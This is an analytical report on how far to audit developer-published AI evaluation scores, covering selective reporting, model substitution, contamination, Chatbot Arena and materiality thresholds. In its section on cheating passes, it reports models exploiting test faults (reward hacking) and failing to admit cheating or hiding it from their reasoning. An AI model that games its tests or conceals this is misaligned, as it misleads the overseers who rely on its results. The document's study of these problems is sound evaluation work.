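# How much to audit developer-reported AI evaluation results, and how much misreporting to tolerate

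## Reported evaluation results and outside checks

A frontier model evaluation tests one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. For example, GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, with automatic checks to decide whether the model's code solves each one. Both produce a percentage score. Other evaluations don't produce a simple score. For instance, experts may try to get a model to break into a well-defended browser and then write up how far it got.

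AI developers run most of the evaluations that the public hears about. When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it publishes a table of scores in a blog post, and often a longer system card or model card that also covers safety tests. Outside evaluators include non-profits such as METR and Epoch AI, commercial firms, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. But *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), a study of 34 models, describes scores at the frontier as mostly self-reported, with independent verification coming weeks to months after a release.

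Part of the reason is that the developer has the model first. It also has things that nobody outside has, such as versions without safeguards and the full record of test runs. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments work from public information and public products. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly use the published results rather than repeat the evaluations, partly because using them takes no computing power.

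The developers' dominance has exceptions. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 release-time developer reports with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, and found that the later sources covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Their interviews with developers suggest that this is because companies give low priority to disclosures about data, labour and costs unless those disclosures help adoption or satisfy a rule.

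### From a test run to a published score

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a long table of results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a coding test, compared with 47.5% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 53.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for several steps between the test run and the 53.3% figure.

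OpenAI states that it ran its own models either in its research environment or through its API (the interface through which customers' programs reach the model), and that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Readers can't tell which of the two produced the 53.3%, or how large any difference from ChatGPT is.

For FrontierCode, OpenAI also added a message telling the model, among other things, to avoid excessive test files and to follow the conventions of the code it was editing. The company prints the message in a footnote and says it did not optimise the prompt for the test, but outsiders cannot see how many other messages it tried, if any.

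An agentic test, in which the model acts over many steps instead of answering once, also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds results back to it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies the scaffold as the choice in the test set-up that affects scores most. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold alone changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both figures are larger than the 5.8 points that separate Astra from its predecessor on FrontierCode, though they come from a different test and do not transfer directly.

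The model's test environment can also break or leak answers. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. Anthropic lowered one Claude Opus 4.6 score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved check flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The change is tiny, but it matters to outsiders that finding the unintended solutions required transcripts that Anthropic held.

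Some tests use a second AI model to mark the answers, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of that model can change the score noticeably.

The developer also decides which results to publish. OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much computation the model spends on a problem. Readers don't learn how the model scored at other settings or how many times OpenAI repeated each run. The developer also chooses the tests, including some internal ones that outsiders cannot run. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across their 2025 releases. Of these, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. They regard the published results as a curated subset of what each company measures. OpenAI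 did include an unfavourable result in the same table, where Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

Better documentation would leave less to take on trust, but current documentation is patchy. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outsiders on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.15 for how the testers carried out the evaluation, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological danger with a checklist of recommended details. Many of the details appeared in only some of the reports, and a few appeared in none.

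None of this shows that the published scores are wrong. Epoch AI took one model from each of eight developers, compared the reported GPQA Diamond score with its own runs, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. (For Mistral, the "reported" score came from a third party whose figure the company had endorsed.) This is decent evidence against gross inflation on a famous public test, though inflation would be most foolish there because anyone can repeat the test. It is weaker evidence against gaps of a few points. Epoch's scores had standard errors (the typical distance by which chance moves a score) of 2 to 3.2 points. For six of the eight models, a reported score five points above Epoch's would not have counted as a significant difference.

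### Results that should look high and results that should look low

FrontierCode produces a *capability result*. A high score attracts customers and investors, so a developer that distorts the score will inflate it. A *danger result* measures something people fear, such as a model's ability to help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a developer may prefer a low score.

The preference comes from the consequences of a high score. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the consequences inside the company: encryption of the stored model, monitoring of everything it did with tools, alignment tests it had to pass before staff could use it, and a pause for any work that did not yet meet these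 rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber tasks. These measures cost money and time, and a lower score might have avoided them. Brundage and colleagues describe the corresponding pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

An evaluation's subject alone doesn't show whether the developer would prefer a high or low score. On its launch page, OpenAI advertises a perfect 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score helps sell the model to security professionals, but it is also evidence of danger. OpenAI also built and ran a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible hacking task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI benefits twice from that zero, as a selling point and as a reason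 for less concern about the model. An evaluator therefore has to ask, for each result, how a higher number would affect the developer.

Counting refusals as correct answers would inflate the score on a coding test, but it is the cautious choice on a danger test, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and a refusal can hide an ability that the model has. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that it counts refusals as successes on tests of knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, which gives a conservative upper bound on performance. The commentary attributes the few large jumps in Astra's scores on these tests to this adjustment.

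Outside groups test AI models for dangers, but the public may learn of their findings through the developer's own account. For example, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says METR's external testing was consistent with one of its own risk assessments.

### An example, and the terms of an audit

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 80% on a 500-item test, but the model's true score is 75%. The true score is the average the model would reach over many runs under the conditions the developer describes. The developer has overstated the number of correct answers by 25, reporting 400 instead of 375. These numbers and the probabilities below are illustrative.

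A *misreport* is any reported result that gives a false picture of the model through falsehood, selection or omission, whether or not anyone intended it. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The system card had therefore contained a misreport for 19 days, with no sign of bad faith. *Selective reporting* is a type of misreport in which a developer publishes true results because they are favourable and leaves out the rest. For example, a developer might run a test five times, score 80% once and about 74% the other times, and publish only the 80%.

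An *audit* is any check of a reported result that requires the evaluator to use money, time or access. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean an examination of a whole company's safety practices, and propose four levels of assurance for it.) In a *rerun*, the evaluator gives the model the 500 items again and compares scores, which requires having the test and the right version of the model. In a *records check*, the developer opens its files and the evaluator inspects the logs, transcripts and list of runs, where it might find the other four attempts.

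The *audit rate*, q, is the probability that an evaluator audits a given report. The *detection probability*, d, is the probability that an audit exposes a misreport when there is one. A developer that misreports therefore faces a q × d chance of exposure. If an evaluator audits one report in five (q = 0.2) and its audits expose half of the misreports they examine (d = 0.5), that chance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

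Whether a one-in-ten chance of being caught deters the developer depends on the stakes. The *gain*, G, is what the developer gets from an undetected misreport, such as the extra customers it attracts by reporting 80% instead of 75% or, for a danger result, the delay and safeguards it avoids. The *penalty*, F, is the harm the developer suffers from a detected misreport on top of losing that gain, such as lost trust, lost contracts, or fines where a law provides for them.

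*Commitment* is the evaluator's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rate and to act on what it finds. Binding itself is hard because once a report is out and looks honest, auditing it is expensive and will probably turn up nothing. The evaluator is therefore tempted to skip the audit, and a developer that foresees this can misreport without fear of being caught. Acting on a finding can be just as hard. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports a California legislator's worry that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent.

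An evaluator with a limited budget then has to decide how many reports to check, how thoroughly to check each one, what to let pass, and where to look first. Its *materiality threshold* is the size of discrepancy below which it takes no action. With a threshold of six points, it would take no action in the example. *Tolerated misreporting* covers misreporting below the threshold, along with any other misreporting that the evaluator foresees and chooses not to pay to prevent. The choice of where to look first matters because a five-point error in a weapons test is unlikely to do the same harm as one in a crowded coding table.

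Most of the theory for these decisions predates frontier AI. Since the 1970s economists have studied what they call costly state verification, in which one party reports something it knows and the other can learn the truth only by paying to check. For example, taxpayers know their own income, policyholders know the size of their losses, and managers know the state of their company's books. AI evaluation is a close analogy, but a tax authority sees a great many similar returns every year and can impose fines. An AI evaluator deals with perhaps a dozen developers, whose reports differ from one release to the next, and it cannot fine anyone if it is a non-profit.

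## Forms of inflated and selective reporting

A reader who sees "80%" next to a model's name in a launch table usually assumes that a test run produced the number, that the model tested is the one on sale, that another run would give about the same score, and that the rivals in the table were tested under similar conditions. The reader also assumes that the problems were new to the model, that it actually solved the ones marked as solved, and that the developer isn't withholding worse results from other tests. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, which gives seven forms of misreport. The table below applies them to the example from the previous section, in which the developer reports 80% and the true score is 75%.

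| Form | What lies behind the 80% | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| False record | A run that never took place, or that gave a different score | The number |
| Substituted model | A version that customers cannot use | The name beside the number |
| Best of many | The highest of several runs, variants or checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training), with no mention of the others | The impression that 80% is a typical result |
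| Favourable settings | A better scaffold, more attempts or more computing power than readers would expect | The conditions, or the comparison with rivals |
| Omitted tests | A genuine 80%, and silence about tests where the model did worse | The impression that the published tests represent the rest |
| Items seen in training | Answers that the model had partly memorised | The assumption that the problems were new |
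| Passes won by cheating | Some passes that the model reached in a way the task forbids | The mark of "solved" on those items |

Of the seven forms, only a false record involves reporting a number that no run produced. In the other six, the developer could show a real score of 80% in its files. Most of the forms can also lower the reported score on a test for a dangerous capability. For example, a developer can publish the lowest score from several runs or test the model with a poor scaffold.

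None of the cases below involves a fabricated run, and Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond showed no sign of one. Developers could fabricate runs with less risk on tests that only they can run, and outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing records of the runs.

### Where disclosure changes the verdict

Suppose the developer gave the model ten attempts at each problem, counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked, and printed "ten attempts" beside the 80%. The setting is unusual, but this isn't a misreport, because the developer disclosed it. If the next column lists rivals' single-attempt scores without a similar note, the comparison is false even though the developer's own number is true.

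A result is harder to classify when the launch post gives only the number and the note about it is deep inside the system card. A workable test is whether a competent reader who sees the number and the notes printed next to it would form a wrong belief about the model. By that test, the launch post contains a misreport but the system card doesn't.

Disclosure can also be partial. Readers can tell from OpenAI's phrase "the maximum at any effort" that they are seeing a maximum, but they can't work out from it how much to subtract.

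A different borderline case arises when a developer tests its model with a scaffold it built for that model. The score reflects what customers are buying if the scaffold comes with the product, but if the developer keeps the scaffold for internal use, it needs to tell readers that nobody else can use the system it tested.

### The best of many tries

Selection can inflate a score even when every log entry is accurate, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. The numbers here are illustrative.

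Suppose a model has a true score of 75% on the 500-item test, and each item is an independent draw with a 75% chance of success. The score then varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 500), or 1.94 percentage points. Now suppose the developer trains 27 equally good variants, tests each one once and publishes the highest score. The largest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will average about 78.9%, which is 2.0 × 1.94, or about 3.9 points, above the true score.

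| Number of tries | Average excess of the best score (points) | Chance that the best score is 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 27 | 3.9 | 12% |
| 43 | 4.2 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 39% |

Five tries give more than half the gain that 27 give, so an evaluator shouldn't be greatly reassured to hear that a developer ran a test "only a few times".

For reruns of a single model, 3.9 points is an upper limit, because in practice a model solves some items every time and fails others every time, and those items add no variation. If it always solves 60% of the items, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the remaining 30%, its true score is still 75%, but the standard deviation falls to 1.2 points. The best of 27 runs then beats the average by only 2.4 points.

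If the variants differ in true quality, the gain is larger and part of it is real. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, the same as the noise. The best observed score then exceeds the average by about 5.5 points. On average, half of that gain reflects higher quality, which customers get if the developer releases the winning variant, and the other half is luck. A developer can therefore have a good reason to test many variants and still publish an inflated score.

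### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from the results of head-to-head comparisons.

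In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers could enter several unnamed variants at once, look at the scores and make only the preferred one public. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

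*The Leaderboard Illusion* does not measure how much Meta gained, because the private variants' scores were not available. It supports the case for an advantage with a proof, a simulation and an experiment. The proof shows that the expected maximum of two or more noisy scores is higher than the expected value of any one of them. For the experiment, Cohere's own models were entered on the leaderboard. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

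In its published reply, Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about the spread of scores. Arena's own analysis put the gain from testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, fading to zero as fresh votes come in. Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It denied secret favouritism, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants as far as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

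Arena has a point about the simulation. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the body of the paper. Both cannot be right for the same set-up. By the arithmetic above, gaining 100 points from 10 equally good variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and gaining 50 points from 20 requires about 27. Arena's figure of 11 points from 50 variants fits a standard deviation of about 5.

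Cohere's experiment suggests a figure in between. The intervals around the two identical copies' scores were roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 22 points. That is far below the simulated 100, but four models scored within a 17-point range, so an extra 22 points could move a model up several places.

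The overlap between the identical copies' scores is a weaker objection. It does show that the gap was ordinary noise, but a provider that keeps the higher of two scores is exploiting that noise.

Arena is right about the effect of fresh votes on a live leaderboard. If a provider chooses a variant based on 2,000 votes and 2,000 new votes are then added, about half of the inflation due to luck disappears. Arena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. A launch table of fixed benchmark results has no such correction, so the 78.9% in the example stays there until someone reruns the test.

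Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants that a provider can test at once. Publishing every score would deal with the misreport itself. Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case partly because it was the easiest to observe. The count of 27 does not show how often developers select among runs on tests they conduct themselves, where outsiders cannot see the attempts.

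### Llama 4 and the model behind the score

Meta tested its 27 variants just before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. An experimental chat version of one of these models, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The version that the public could download later ranked 32nd.

Meta's announcement had described the high-scoring version as an experimental chat version. A careful reader could therefore tell that it was not exactly the released model, but not that the difference amounted to 30 places in the ranking. By the test above this is still a misreport, since even a careful reader would have expected the downloadable Maverick to rank near the top. Singh and colleagues warn that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to match the one available to customers. Arena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile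 with the Maverick case.

Critics also accused Meta of training on test items, which the company denied. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, described a different practice to the Financial Times. *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, by Heikkilä, quotes him as admitting that the "results were fudged a little bit" and adds, in Heikkilä's own words, that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

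LeCun's account and Meta's denial are compatible. A company can keep test items out of its training data and still use one model variant for a coding test and another for a chat test. Every score in the resulting row would be genuine, but no single model would have produced them all.

It is less clear how much weight LeCun's words deserve. He was a senior insider with little reason to invent a scandal at his own employer. But he was also leaving to start his own company, on poor terms with Meta's new AI leadership, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently claimed almost no involvement in the language-model project since the first Llama. He didn't name the benchmarks in the published interview. Meta's GPQA Diamond result for Maverick may well have been accurate, since Epoch AI's rerun found no significant gap from the reported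 score.

This is one prominent case, so it is weak evidence of how often substitution happens. Substitution is hard to detect when the developer runs the test itself, because outsiders normally never get access to the version that earned the score.

### Settings, attempts and providers

Allowing more attempts per problem can raise a score more than most improvements to the model do. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem will solve half of them in one attempt, on average. If it gets three independent attempts and any success counts, it will solve 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, but a reader who mistakes a three-attempt score for a single-attempt score will still overrate the model.

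The choice of scaffold can change scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, and Epoch AI notes that the effect is largest for weaker models. Prompt wording and temperature (a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers) made little difference when Epoch AI tested an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the noise for a test of 198 questions.

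Developers have also found that the software connecting a test to a model can have large effects on scores. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its newer programming interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. It also cites the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

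These choices have no neutral setting. Using the same scaffold for every model makes comparisons easier, but it may suit one model and handicap another. A custom scaffold can show a model's full ability, but it also lets the developer keep adjusting until the score goes up. Favourable settings are therefore misreporting only when the developer leaves readers to assume different ones, for example by tuning the scaffold for its own model and running a rival's model with default settings, without disclosing the difference.

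Outside evaluators face a similar problem, because an open model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Anyone can download an open model's files, but evaluators often pay one of the many hosting companies for access instead. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports, based on Epoch's chart, that the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with two of the hosts and below 40% with two others.

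The score halved because of problems with hosting, not a change in the model. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was high, cut answers short or sent back nothing, and Epoch counted these errors as wrong answers after up to three retries. Epoch did this to compare hosts and says its normal published scores follow a stricter practice. One host ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so all three levels gave the same score. New models fared worse than established ones, which is awkward because evaluators want to test new models first.

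An evaluator that reran GLM-4.6 through one of the bad hosts would therefore find a 40-point gap and could accuse an honest developer of misreporting. This problem mainly affects open models, since developers usually host their closed models themselves.

Epoch's measurements show how much developers could manipulate results on a few tests, but not how often they do. Staufer and colleagues found in their audit cards that disclosure is patchy, so in many reports a reader couldn't tell an honest choice of settings from a self-serving one.

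### Tests left out

Omitting tests can inflate results in the same way as reporting only the best of many runs. Suppose a new model is only as good as the old one. The developer runs both on 20 tests, where each score has a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The difference between the two scores on each test then has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and the new model will come out ahead on about half the tests by luck. If the developer publishes only those tests, the table shows the new model winning every time, by an average of 2.2 points. The numbers are again illustrative, but this example shows why small, consistent leads across a hand-picked set of tests are weak evidence of progress.

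Developers don't report every test they run, and readers don't expect them to. Omission becomes misreporting when a developer selects favourable results and invites readers to draw a conclusion about the whole from them. For example, a company misreports if it runs six coding tests, loses on three, and publishes only the other three scores under the claim "Our best coding model yet". The same table is fair if the company chose those three tests before seeing any results.

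Baack and colleagues found that most highlighted benchmarks appear for only one developer. Selective publication could explain this, but so could the more innocent possibility that companies build different products and care about different tasks. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which evaluations developers ran but did not publish, and the data covers only published results.

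Some companies also report scores on their own private tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes the launch of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI reported 73.1% on an internal programming test, against 68.5% for its previous model. OpenAI gave no scores for rivals and didn't explain what the test contained or how the company had vetted it. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also published scores on internal tests. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside these companies can check the numbers. This alone doesn't make them misreports, and the items in an internal test are less likely to have leaked onto the web. But internal tests give a developer the most freedom to choose what it reports, because it can design, drop and replace a test without anyone noticing.

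### Test items seen in training

Developers train models on text from the web, where benchmark questions and their answers often end up. A model that has seen an item may recall the answer instead of working it out. If the model has memorised 20% of a test and has a 75% chance on each of the remaining questions, it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, which is 80%. Rerunning the test any number of times would give 80% again. The developer has reported the score accurately, but it overstates how well the model will do on new problems.

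Under the previous section's definition, the true score here would also be 80%, so the definition needs a small correction. One of the conditions a reader assumes is that the problems are new to the model, so the true score is the model's average on comparable problems it hasn't seen.

Some of the evidence that this happens comes from developers. Ganhotra notes that at the GPT-5.5 launch, OpenAI put an asterisk on its score for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, because laboratories had noted evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 scores, saying that its screens had flagged some of the problems in three versions of the test. Ganhotra complains that the companies keep reporting the scores anyway. The footnotes count as disclosure, but they would be more useful if each came with a second score that excluded the flagged problems.

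Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that compared test items closely resembling models' training data with items that resembled it least. On two popular coding tests, performance on the two groups differed by 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may be due to the familiar problems being easier rather than to memorisation.

A developer can also train on material that resembles a test without copying it. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't carry over to the live leaderboard.

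It would be harsh to call such training misreporting. Students who practise on past papers aren't cheating, and the users who typed the prompts presumably want good answers to similar ones. But the developer does misreport if it presents the gain as a general improvement when it knows that scores on other tests hardly changed.

Contamination is probably common on old public tests because nobody can keep a public test off the web. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 partly because of contamination. Outsiders usually can't tell how much contamination inflates a given model's score because they can't search the training data.

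### Passes won by cheating

A model can sometimes pass an agentic test without doing the task, by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. The automatic grader records a success, and unless someone reads the transcript, the developer may publish the result in good faith.

The effect on a result can be very large. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted a success as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

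| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The largest figure is at least 23 times the smallest, though all three come from the same model and the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. The standard method may understate Sol's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, or overstate it if some cheating went undetected. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

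METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. An honest developer that relied only on the automatic marks would have arrived at the figure of over 270 hours, so even honest developers need to publish their rule for handling cheating along with the score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. In its cybersecurity tests, five models tried to cheat unprompted, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs each, according to The Decoder. AISI counts any action that takes a shortcut to the goal and is either outside the task's scope or banned by its rules, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* explains. An attempt doesn't always earn a pass, so these rates don't translate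 directly into inflated scores.

AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often gave no hint of it in their written reasoning. A developer therefore can't rule out cheating by questioning the model, so somebody has to monitor what the model did.

In December, the safety-testing company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The best group, made up of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which follows a report by TechCrunch, lists much higher rates for some other models, including 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

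Those rates come from 25 scenarios that Gray Swan built to measure this behaviour, so they don't mean that 63% of Gemini's passes on an ordinary benchmark are false. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI laboratories, though it says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. The spread between models is probably more useful than the rates themselves, because it means an evaluator can't apply the same correction for cheating to every developer's scores.

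Sometimes the test is almost entirely at fault. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger models on SWE-bench. An outside developer then found that a misconfigured test environment had given the model access to the existing solutions, and that the model had read them. By then the score had attracted wide attention.

### Intended and unintended misreports

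A misreport is intentional if the developer knows, when it publishes, that the report will mislead readers. If LeCun's account is right, the developer entered different models for different benchmarks, which can hardly happen by accident. Contamination and cheating are usually accidental, and OpenAI's misconfiguration of its health tests clearly was too.

Selective reporting is harder to classify, because a large company can publish an inflated score even when everyone involved acts reasonably and nobody intends to mislead. One team tests several checkpoints and reports the best score. Another reruns a test after an apparent technical fault, but is more likely to suspect a fault when the score is low. A third team compiles the launch table from the scores it receives.

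Misreporting can also become deliberate after publication. If a developer finds cheating in its transcripts a week after the launch, the score was an honest mistake until then, but leaving it in place is a choice. A company that has the transcripts and avoids reading them is somewhere in between. Outsiders can seldom prove what anyone knew, but the number of runs and the contents of the transcripts are recorded.

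Unintended misreports are probably more common than deliberate ones, because there are many ways to get a number wrong by accident. But the evidence is skewed towards that conclusion, because outsiders can detect the causes of unintended misreports more easily than deliberate selection. AISI and Gray Swan can measure a model's cheating by running it themselves, and anyone can search the web for a public test's answers. A discarded run is recorded only in the developer's files, so deliberate selection could be widespread without making the public record look much different.

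## Which misreports do the most harm

An evaluator can't look for every form of misreport in every launch table, so it needs a way to compare a discarded coding run with a badly run weapons test. A misreport does harm when it leads someone to decide differently. For example, a company may buy the wrong model, or a developer may leave out a safeguard. The expected harm is therefore

H = p × C,

where p is the probability that the misreport changes a decision and C is the cost of the changed decision. If several people rely on the same result, their harms add up.

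The size of an error affects the harm only by changing p and C, so size alone can be a misleading measure of harm. Suppose a developer reports 85% on a coding test when its model's true score is 80%. A thousand companies read the table, 2% of them switch to this model because of the extra five points, and each loses $5,000 because the model suits it slightly worse than the one it would otherwise have used. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $100,000.

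Now suppose a developer reports 48% on a danger test when the true score is 52%, and its policy requires an extra safeguard at 50%. This error is smaller, but it is certain to remove the safeguard, so p is 1. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) offers one yardstick for the cost, since its definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If the safeguard would have cut the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, leaving it out costs $1 million in expectation, minus the cost of the safeguard. These numbers are all illustrative, and the 1 in 1,000 deserves the most caution, because at 1 in 10,000 the two misreports would do about equal harm.

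### Materiality in financial auditing

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because company accounts usually contain some small errors. In the US, audits of listed companies follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2105*. That standard uses the Supreme Court's definition, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have thought it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. Britain's Financial Reporting Council similarly asks whether a misstatement or omission could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people using the accounts.

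Both definitions are about p, the chance that the error changes what a reader does, and neither contains a percentage. Accountants developed a rule of thumb that errors below 5% are immaterial. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts 5% as a starting point but rejects it as a sufficient test. It gives the example of a company that overstates its earnings by 4%, and argues that the error could well be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, or keeps the company within the terms of its loans. The danger score of 48% resembles the loan case, since a four-point error makes the developer appear to comply with a rule.

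The SEC staff also treated intent as evidence of materiality, because managers who misstate earnings on purpose presumably believe the amount matters to investors. Likewise, if a developer deliberately publishes the lowest of five runs on a danger test, an evaluator can infer that somebody at the company thought the difference mattered.

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 applies the same idea to AI. It prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it gives no percentage either.

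Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors set one materiality level for the accounts as a whole and lower levels for any accounts where smaller errors would influence a reasonable investor. They then use a still lower figure, the tolerable misstatement, because uncorrected and undetected errors can add up.

Errors can add up in AI evaluation too, when several tests feed into one safety judgement. If six danger scores are each a point too low, each error may look immaterial. But if the errors were due only to chance, each score would be as likely to be too high as too low, and all six would be too low only once in 64 times. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* asks auditors to consider whether estimates that are each reasonable, but all lean the same way, indicate management bias.

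### A threshold for each result

An evaluator can set its materiality threshold by measuring how far a reported result is from the nearest score at which someone would act differently. For a capability result, that is often a rival's score, and for a danger result, it is the score that triggers a safeguard.

| Reported result (illustrative) | Nearest decision point | Distance | What changes at that point |
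|---|---|---|---|
| 48% on a danger test | Trigger at 50% | 2 points | A safeguard |
| 20% on a danger test | Trigger at 50% | 30 points | A safeguard |
| 85% on a coding test | Rival at 83% | 2 points | Some purchases |
| 85% on a coding test | Rival at 70% | 15 points | Few purchases |

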